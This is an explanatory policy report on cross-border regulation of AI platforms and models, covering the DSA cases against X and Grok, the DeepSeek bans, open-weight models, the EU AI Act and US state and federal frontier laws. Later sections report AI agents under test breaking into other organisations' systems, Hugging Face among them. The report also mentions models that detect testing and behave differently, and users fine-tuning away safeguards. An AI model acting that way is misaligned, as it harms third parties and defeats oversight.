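The US government has treated European enforcement against American platforms as censorship and an attack on American business. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its blue check marks misled users about whose identity X had verified. Later that month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress American opinions. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH. The US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies.

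X is challenging the fine in the EU's General Court. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Commission spokesperson responded that Europe had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that it enforced them objectively.

The censorship complaint is weak for Grok's images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in 2025, makes it a US federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The complaint is stronger against the DSA's vaguer duties, such as reducing risks to "civic discourse", which a regulator could use to discourage lawful opinions.

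The Commission fined Temu more than it fined X, and it has also made preliminary findings against TikTok and several pornography sites. These cases count against the claim that Europe singles out American companies, although its strictest rules do fall heavily on them because they run most of the largest services.

Outsiders cannot tell whether American pressure has slowed the Grok case. The investigation behind the €120 million fine took two years, so ten months without a decision is not unusual. X has also cooperated with the Commission, at least in part. In July 2026 the Commission approved the company's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

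Retaliation is a greater danger for countries with less economic power than the EU. In July 2025, Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, citing Brazil's treatment of American platforms and its prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. A government thinking of blocking an American chatbot now has to consider how tariffs could hurt its exporters, as well as how the decision would affect its internet users.

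### Regulators who talk but cannot act together

By the end of January 2026, authorities in at least eight countries were asking X and xAI much the same questions. Some of these authorities belong to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which Ireland's media regulator chaired at the time. Jahangir describes the network as a forum for coordination with no enforcement powers.

That month it published a paper on checking users' ages, in which it warned against "regulatory forum shopping", where companies exploit gaps between jurisdictions. The members had no comparable joint position on Grok. Ofcom said they were cooperating, but that national laws and limits on sharing information shaped what they could do. When Jahangir asked for details, the regulators gave none.

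Some of the obstacles are legal. Ofcom was investigating illegal content, Canada's privacy commissioner consent to the use of personal data, and the Commission risk assessments, so a finding in one case does not prove a breach in another. Regulators also obtain many documents under compulsory powers, and the law restricts with whom they can share those documents.

Test results would be easier to share, because whether Grok will undress a person in a photograph is the same factual question in London, Brasília and Amsterdam, though the answer may differ where xAI restricts the feature. Regulators could agree on a set of tests, run them from several countries on the same day and publish the results, which would also show where xAI had switched the feature off. The evidence can be simple, since Offlimits, which has no official powers, persuaded a judge with a few screenshots.

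South Korea's communications regulator has suggested that the network could one day lead joint investigations. Each member would need authorisation from its own legislature to take part. Even then, only a national authority or, in the EU, the Commission could impose a fine or block.

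## DeepSeek and models that anyone can download

xAI could restrict Grok's image editing for everyone at once because the feature ran on servers it controlled. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, also runs a chatbot on its own servers, but it publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of its models as well. Anyone can download these files and run a model without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. A government that wants to limit DeepSeek therefore has three possible targets:

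- the app, which people install from Apple's or Google's store
- the service, which runs on DeepSeek's servers and also has a website
- the model files, which anyone can copy

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model it said could rival much larger American systems at a fraction of the cost. Privacy regulators in Europe and Asia soon objected to how the company handled users' data.

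### What happened to the app, the service and the files

| Measure | The app | The service | The model files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 30 January 2025 | Already missing from Italian app stores | Order to stop processing Italians' data | Unaffected |
| South Korea, 15 February 2025 | No new downloads until 28 April | Website stayed open | Unaffected |
| Berlin, 27 June 2025 | Apple and Google refused to remove it | DeepSeek had refused to stop sending data to China | Unaffected |
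| United States, 24 July 2026 | Civilian agencies must remove it | Agencies must stop buying it | Agencies must also remove other companies' products built with DeepSeek |

On the day it received DeepSeek's answer to its questions, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had said that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them, which the Garante (2025) found "entirely unsatisfactory". Clearview had used a similar argument, but it was weaker for DeepSeek, which had Italian users. The Garante could not switch off a server in China, and according to datenschutz notizen, DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy although the app was no longer in the stores.

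South Korea had more success because DeepSeek cooperated. The company named a local representative and, on the privacy regulator's recommendation, stopped new downloads of its app on 15 February. Its website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that the regulator found DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission.

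The suspension led DeepSeek to add a privacy policy in Korean and an option to refuse data transfers to companies in China and the United States. DeepSeek had followed only some of the recommendations when the app returned after ten weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The company decided when to bring the app back and did not need the regulator's approval.

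On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its app from Germany, stop sending Germans' data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. According to *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* (Matussek, 2025), Kamp could have fined the company but chose not to because she could not have enforced the fine in China. Clearview's unpaid fines suggest that she was right. Instead of fining DeepSeek, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

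The stores must review such a notice promptly, but they decide whether to remove the app, and both refused. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, says that the office would next use the stores' own complaint procedures and might then go to an out-of-court dispute body. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this method asks app stores to act almost as judges in complicated privacy disputes. The objection is fair because an app store is badly placed to decide whether Chinese law protects Germans' data well enough. A binding order from a regulator or court would be a better basis for removing an app.

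Bans on using DeepSeek on government devices are the easiest to enforce, because a government is giving orders to its own staff. NASA, the US Defense Department and Texas had adopted such bans by mid-2025, according to The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025). In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

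The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports. A Virginia software company that has never dealt with DeepSeek could therefore lose a federal customer for building its product on DeepSeek's free model. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

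Private companies and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved adding the company to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no change by mid-October. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, so adding DeepSeek would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models.

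### Why nobody can recall a copy

Downloadable files did not undermine the privacy regulators' main aim. A hospital in Milan that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers avoids the Garante's concern because it sends no patient data to China. Downloads are a much greater problem when the danger lies in what the model can do, because every copy can do it.

Suppose DeepSeek discovered that one of its models was unusually good at breaking into hospital computers. It could change its online service the same day. It could also delete the model files from its pages, but people who had already downloaded them would still have them and could post them elsewhere. DeepSeek has no list of these people, and it can't update their copies the way Waymo can install new software on every car it owns, because a downloaded model works without contacting its developer. The licence does not help either, because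 DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model under MIT terms, which let anyone copy, change and sell it.

A user can also remove the safeguards. A chatbot on a company's server has usually been trained to refuse some requests, and separate filters check what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who runs the model at home can leave out the filters. They can also weaken the refusals by training the model a little further on examples in which it answers forbidden questions, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

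Personal data raises a similar problem. The Berlin commissioner's annual report warns that if a language model has absorbed someone's data, removing it may require the developer to delete or retrain the whole model. For a published model, that would mean deleting or replacing every copy. An objection to the use of personal data is therefore most useful before training begins.

The largest models are somewhat easier for authorities to police because of their size. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up about 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Few people have a computer with that much memory, so most would have to rent one. Smaller models run on a laptop, where no company can see what the user is doing.

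### Who is still within reach

Even if the developer is out of reach, authorities and victims can often find somebody else who handles the model. Their duties differ:

- *Hosting sites*, such as Hugging Face, store the files for others to download. In the EU, a host must offer a way to report illegal content and act quickly once it knows about some, but it does not have to search for it. Whether a model's weights can themselves be illegal content is largely untested. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the host from many civil claims over files that others uploaded.
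- *Cloud providers* that only rent out computers generally have no duty to check which models their customers run. A provider that sells access to an open-weight model as its own service takes on more responsibility, including under privacy law, and could be liable in the EU if the model is defective.
- *Companies that build the model into a product* have the heaviest duties. Under the EU's new directive they answer for the free model as well as for their own work, and in the United States victims can sue them under state law. They also need the same permits as anyone else.
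- *Users* must obey the ordinary law. A man in Britain who undresses a colleague with a downloaded model commits the same crime as one who uses Grok. But EU privacy law exempts purely personal activities, so it rarely applies to a hobbyist at home.

Removing a model from a popular host would make casual misuse less convenient, but a determined criminal could still find another copy. A limit on products is easier to enforce. California's ban on chatbot toys, for instance, applies to a teddy bear whether it runs on a downloaded model or uses OpenAI's servers.

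### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would make it easier to sue over foreign AI. It was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to BillTrack50.

A foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making an AI system available there. The agent would have to be a permanent resident of the country and accept the role in writing. The Attorney General would keep a public register of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that has no agent from deploying its systems. The requirement is a hard legal limit, but a developer could meet it by filing little more than a form.

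If a developer named an agent, a victim would not have to serve papers in China. She still could not collect damages from the agent, because the bill does not make agents liable for the harm, whereas the EU directive makes authorised representatives liable. The bill also contains no provision that a developer who names an agent accepts the jurisdiction of American courts.

Another of the bill's rules would help victims more. If a court has no jurisdiction over the developer, or the developer is insolvent, the victim could recover from the deployer as if the deployer had developed the system. An American company that put DeepSeek's model in a tutoring app might then have to pay for harm caused by the model's defects and try to get the money back from DeepSeek. That risk would give the company a reason to test the model carefully or choose a developer it could sue.

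The bill fits open-weight models less well. It forbids a foreign developer without an agent to "deploy" a system, and defines a deployer as someone who uses or operates one. A company that only posts files on a website could argue that it has not deployed a system. Even if it lost that argument, an injunction would not erase the copies people had already downloaded.

It is also unclear who would pay for harm after someone removes a model's safeguards. The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. DeepSeek's licence permits any change, and developers know that people remove safeguards, so a victim could argue that the exception does not apply. The person who removed the safeguards might also be liable, but the victim would have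 to find that person.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Italy and South Korea took almost the opposite approach. They acted against the app or the service and did not restrict the model files.

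According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), China's draft controls would restrict the core technology of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best. Technology that is already public through open-source releases would be exempt. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is in the top ten but would be exempt because its weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it is closed and has more than two trillion parameters.

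The harder case is a powerful model that is finished but not yet released. AsiaOne reports that China plans simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that some new releases would need permission. China could then stop a dangerous model before anyone abroad had a copy, which no foreign regulator can do. China says it wants to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself, but it is also protecting its technology from rivals, so a Chinese licence would be weak evidence that a model is safe for people in Italy.

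The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final rules arrive, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

### Should developers pay for later misuse?

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The police never find the criminal. Should the hospital be able to sue the developer?

Supporters of liability can argue that the developer chose to release the weights, the one decision nobody can reverse. Before the release, it could have tested what the model would do without its safeguards, left dangerous material out of the training data or kept the weights private. If it never has to pay for misuse, it has less reason to take these precautions. It also can't plausibly claim to be surprised that someone removed the safeguards, because people routinely do this to popular models. Some courts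 would still treat the crime as breaking the chain of causation between the release and the harm.

Opponents can reply that the law doesn't normally make a toolmaker pay for a burglar's crimes. Open weights also have large benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model directly instead of relying on what its developer chooses to disclose. University groups and small companies can build on a model they couldn't afford to train, which gives customers an alternative to the largest developers. A university that faced unlimited liability would probably stop publishing its models, even if they added almost nothing to what criminals could already download.

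Borders weaken the case for broad liability. A developer with assets in California would have to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously, but one in Hangzhou might not. If the Californian developer stopped releasing weights, users could switch to a Chinese model of similar ability, and the hospital would be no safer. The AI LEAD Act would reduce this imbalance for commercial products by making deployers answer for foreign developers, but it would do nothing about a criminal who runs the model alone.

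A narrower rule that would be easier to defend could make a developer liable for releasing a highly capable model without first testing it with the safeguards removed, or for ignoring what the tests found. Victims would still have to show that this carelessness contributed to their harm, which would be difficult if a similar model was already available. But the rule would not affect most university projects, and the developer's home government could enforce it before release, while there was still only one copy to control.

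## Rules for frontier models in the EU and the US states

The EU, California and New York each have a law for frontier models. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and most of the duties they create are to assess and report risks. Only the EU's law expressly lets a regulator take a model off the market.

### How the EU AI Act covers a developer abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2). A San Francisco developer that sells subscriptions in Lisbon must comply even if all its offices and servers are in the United States. The Act also covers a foreign company whose AI system produces output for use in the EU. A recruitment firm in India that uses AI to rank applicants for a bank in Madrid is covered even if the software stays in India.

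Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there (Article 54 of the AI Act). The representative checks that the developer has written its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

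The Act does not make the representative pay the developer's fines, but an injured user may be able to sue the representative under the new Product Liability Directive.

Because the Act depends on a sale or use in the EU, it can miss companies that harm Europeans from outside the market. It bans AI systems that build facial-recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview does. If Clearview sells nothing in the EU and nobody there uses its results, the ban probably doesn't apply to it, even though many of the faces are European. The GDPR reaches further because it covers companies that monitor people in Europe from abroad.

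### What the Act forbids and what it only regulates

The Act's true prohibitions are in Article 5. A company that breaks one can owe up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In outline, they cover:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people's social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting
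- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- scraping faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database
- inferring emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions
- since 2 December 2026, generating child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people who have not consented

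These are all uses of AI or kinds of output. The Act sets no level of capability above which a developer may not sell a model. If a new model could explain how to make a nerve agent, its developer would have to address that risk under the Act's softer rules for general-purpose models.

Article 53 requires nearly every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, explain it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, whose capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

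The duty to reduce risks goes further than disclosure, so a developer that only published an honest report about the nerve agent would be breaking the law. But the Act sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable, so until the Commission steps in, the developer largely decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

The EU has kept the timetable for these duties but postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that already have their own safety rules has until 2 August 2028. The Indian recruitment firm therefore has another year before its main obligations begin. Separately, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply with the duties that were not postponed.

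### The Commission's powers and their first use

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out what it can do now:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model, or have experts test it, and demand access to do so |
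| 93 | Order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before it makes an order under Article 93, it will usually hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers a remedy during those talks, the Commission can make that offer binding.

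If the AI Office tested a model and found that it could guide a novice through an attack on a power station, the Commission could require a filter. If the developer refused, the Commission could impose a hard legal limit by ordering it to stop offering the model in the EU. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could comply within hours by blocking connections from Europe. For an open-weight model, the order would stop only further distribution by the developer in the EU.

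Fines should also work better against OpenAI and its main rivals than they did against Clearview. An American court would be no more willing to collect a fine for the Commission than for Italy, but these companies earn money in Europe and want to keep doing so.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for model developers. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 developers had received one (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The questions covered copyright, transparency and the safety of the most advanced models. Most of the requests went to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office, and the Commission has not said whether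 OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since become the most likely targets of the first formal cases. In the summer of 2026, AI agents they were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation in mid-October. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission is not known to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers so far.

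According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and a developer could argue that this includes an agent that escaped from a test. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that an attack on a real company happens in those conditions. The Commission has the better argument on the Act's purpose, but the drafters were probably thinking of tests that developers choose to run outside the laboratory, not of accidents.

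Staffing may limit the Commission as much as the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each developer that received a letter. National authorities, which will enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing.

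### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect a year later. New York's governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law, so the two are now very similar:

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the frontier rules | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
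| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
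| Express power to stop a release | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No | No |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model that covers its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the law.

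Those penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $300 million, whereas California would have to prove 300 violations to collect the same amount.

Neither state can order a developer to hold back a dangerous model under these laws. SB 53 does limit releases indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model that fails a particular test, releasing one anyway is illegal. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company may therefore bind itself more tightly than a reckless one. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that xAI complies with a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic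 way to demand more.

Legislators in both states tried to go further. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewritten version dropped this ban. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar one.

Illinois has since added a requirement for independent audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier law. Bullock doubts that the audits will be strict, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. A strict auditor could lose the client to a more lenient one, and Europe's vehicle authorities have the same problem with carmakers.

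### Washington's attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws as a whole. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have since tried other ways to block these laws.

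In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and attach conditions to some federal broadband money. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and state liability law remained in force. The task force must persuade judges to strike down state laws, perhaps by arguing that one state may not regulate an industry that operates nationwide. That argument failed in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

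The White House framework of March 2026 was a list of recommendations to Congress. It proposed that states stop regulating AI development but keep general laws, such as those against fraud. It also proposed barring states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. If "penalise" meant only fines, victims could still sue. If it also covered damages, a hospital attacked by a criminal using a downloaded model could lose its claim against the developer, however careless the release had been.

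Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would put much of SB 53 into federal law, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require large developers to pass an audit by a federally licensed organisation every six months.

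The draft would leave ordinary liability law largely intact, because it exempts laws of general application. The families suing OpenAI rely on negligence and product-defect rules that also apply to other products. A verdict that ChatGPT's training made it defective would put pressure on OpenAI to train it differently, but the underlying rule would not be specific to AI. A state statute that created a special liability for training decisions would be much less likely to qualify for the exemption.

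The boundary is less clear for laws about finished products. The draft exempts rules on what happens after a model is deployed, but Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does as well as what it is called. He cites a 2012 case about a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could no longer walk. Federal law did not let states regulate how slaughterhouses operated, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated those operations. Similarly, a state rule that chatbots must never encourage self-harm might be struck down if developers could obey it only by changing how they train their models. California's ban on chatbot toys seems more likely to survive, since a toymaker can comply by leaving the chatbot out.

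Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would also set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). That month McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to a law (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Neither bill is known to have passed by early December.

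### One national rule or several state ones

The three state laws on frontier models are so alike that one set of documents could satisfy most of their requirements. This makes the usual argument for a national rule, that developers should not have to follow 50 different laws, fairly weak for these models. The argument would become stronger if the states began to set different limits on what a model may do.

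A better argument is that the states lack the means to regulate frontier models. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rare expertise and sometimes classified information. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more expertise and resources for complex regulation than any state, and that a federal agency could write detailed rules for auditors, which Illinois's law doesn't expressly allow state officials to do. Other countries would also find a national regulator easier to work with. The EU could hardly agree on common tests with California, New York and Illinois separately while the federal government was trying to override all three states' laws.

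Without such a law, the federal government may turn to its existing powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, used its export-control powers to forbid the company to give foreign nationals access. Bullock says this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The Dutch order on Grok had a similar effect on xAI, because neither company could easily tell whom the rule covered.

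This was a hard limit on a frontier model, and it took effect far faster than any court case could have. But the government improvised it from export controls, which were not written for chatbots. The company had no proper chance to contest the decision, and customers abroad lost a product because of a law they had no say in. A licensing statute could let the government act about as quickly while requiring it to publish its standards and hear the developer's reply.

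Supporters of state laws can argue that states have acted while Congress has not. Three years is a long time in this field, and a state that noticed a new danger in 2027 could not regulate how developers train their models until the override expired. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats criticised the June draft on its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

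Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework so far, but would vote against it unless its override of state law were narrower. A sensible compromise would replace only state rules that have a federal equivalent. Developers would then answer to one regulator on audits and incident reports, and states could still act on dangers that Congress had ignored.

### Counting operations

All these laws need a way to decide which models they cover, and most of them start by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. For a large language model, a common estimate is six operations for every parameter and every token, which is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about

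6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is just over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. Further training to make the model follow instructions or solve problems adds to the total.

This measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training begins, without guessing what the model will be able to do. But it is becoming a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better training methods had produced much of the improvement that used to come from larger computers.

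SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic if even one of its models had crossed the threshold, and outsiders suspect that its largest ones did. But the law would not require a safety report for models below the threshold, however capable they were. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect the company more than most of its rivals, because it believes it trains its models more efficiently.

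If methods keep improving, lowering the threshold tenfold would help only for a while. It would also cover many more models, some of them harmless. The EU's law is more flexible because 10^25 operations create only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users.

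The problem is worse across borders. Governments have discussed limiting AI by treaty and monitoring large data centres to check compliance. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer backslashN fears that Kaplan's figures undermine such plans, because a frontier model may need less computing power than monitors would look for. One reply is that the most dangerous abilities may still appear only in the largest models. Nobody outside the companies can check this, since developers usually keep their training figures secret.

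### Measuring ability or money instead

A threshold based on capability would address the danger directly, because it would cover a dangerous model even if it were small and efficient, and leave out harmless models even if they were large. A law could, for example, apply to any model that helps novices complete the main steps of making a pathogen, or that can break into well-defended networks without human help.

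Even developers struggle to choose the right measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's objection that later training can greatly improve a model without changing that score. Three versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan would instead combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI research it does. He would also let independent evaluators see inside the companies.

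A developer doesn't know the results of these tests until it has trained the model, so it may not know in advance whether the law applies. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A company that wants to avoid regulation also has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities. A regulator with its own testers could reduce that last problem, but an authority in Sacramento or Brussels can't test a model in Hangzhou before its developer offers it for sale or publishes it.

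Revenue is the easiest of the three to verify, because companies must already keep accounts. A revenue threshold also spares universities and start-ups that could not afford an audit. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer that gives its models away, or a laboratory with a rich backer and few customers, could build a highly dangerous model and still have revenue below $500 million. The June draft would exempt even more developers, because its basic duties would apply only to those with revenue above $50 million.

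SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both the revenue threshold and the compute threshold, so the developer of a dangerous model escapes those duties if it falls below either one. China's draft export controls would instead restrict a model that meets any one of several tests, including ranking among the world's ten best. A ranking adjusts as models improve without new legislation, but it always covers ten models, even if all ten are safe or the eleventh is dangerous.

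No single measure can serve every purpose of these laws. Compute and revenue are better suited to deciding who must test a model and give the regulator access, because a company can calculate both in advance. If the tests find a dangerous ability, that finding should decide whether the company may release the model. A developer below both thresholds should lose its exemption once it has evidence of such an ability, since otherwise the most efficient developers would face the fewest checks.

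## The Hugging Face break-in and who pays when an AI agent harms a third party

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts model files for download. The families suing over ChatGPT say that a product harmed its users, but Hugging Face was not using the models that broke in, and OpenAI had not sold those experimental versions to anyone.

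The known damage is small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders reached five customer datasets and no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. A similar accident at a hospital or a bank could be far worse, and the law on who would pay is unsettled.

### The victim has not sued, but others have

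Hugging Face is not known to have sued OpenAI, but a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did on 29 September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST is asking a California judge to forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). It is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

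LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued OpenAI because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was doing nothing, and suggested there were "structural reasons" for that, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). One reason may be that OpenAI publishes some of its models on Hugging Face's platform. LASST has to show that it was itself injured, and says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverted staff time can count as an injury.

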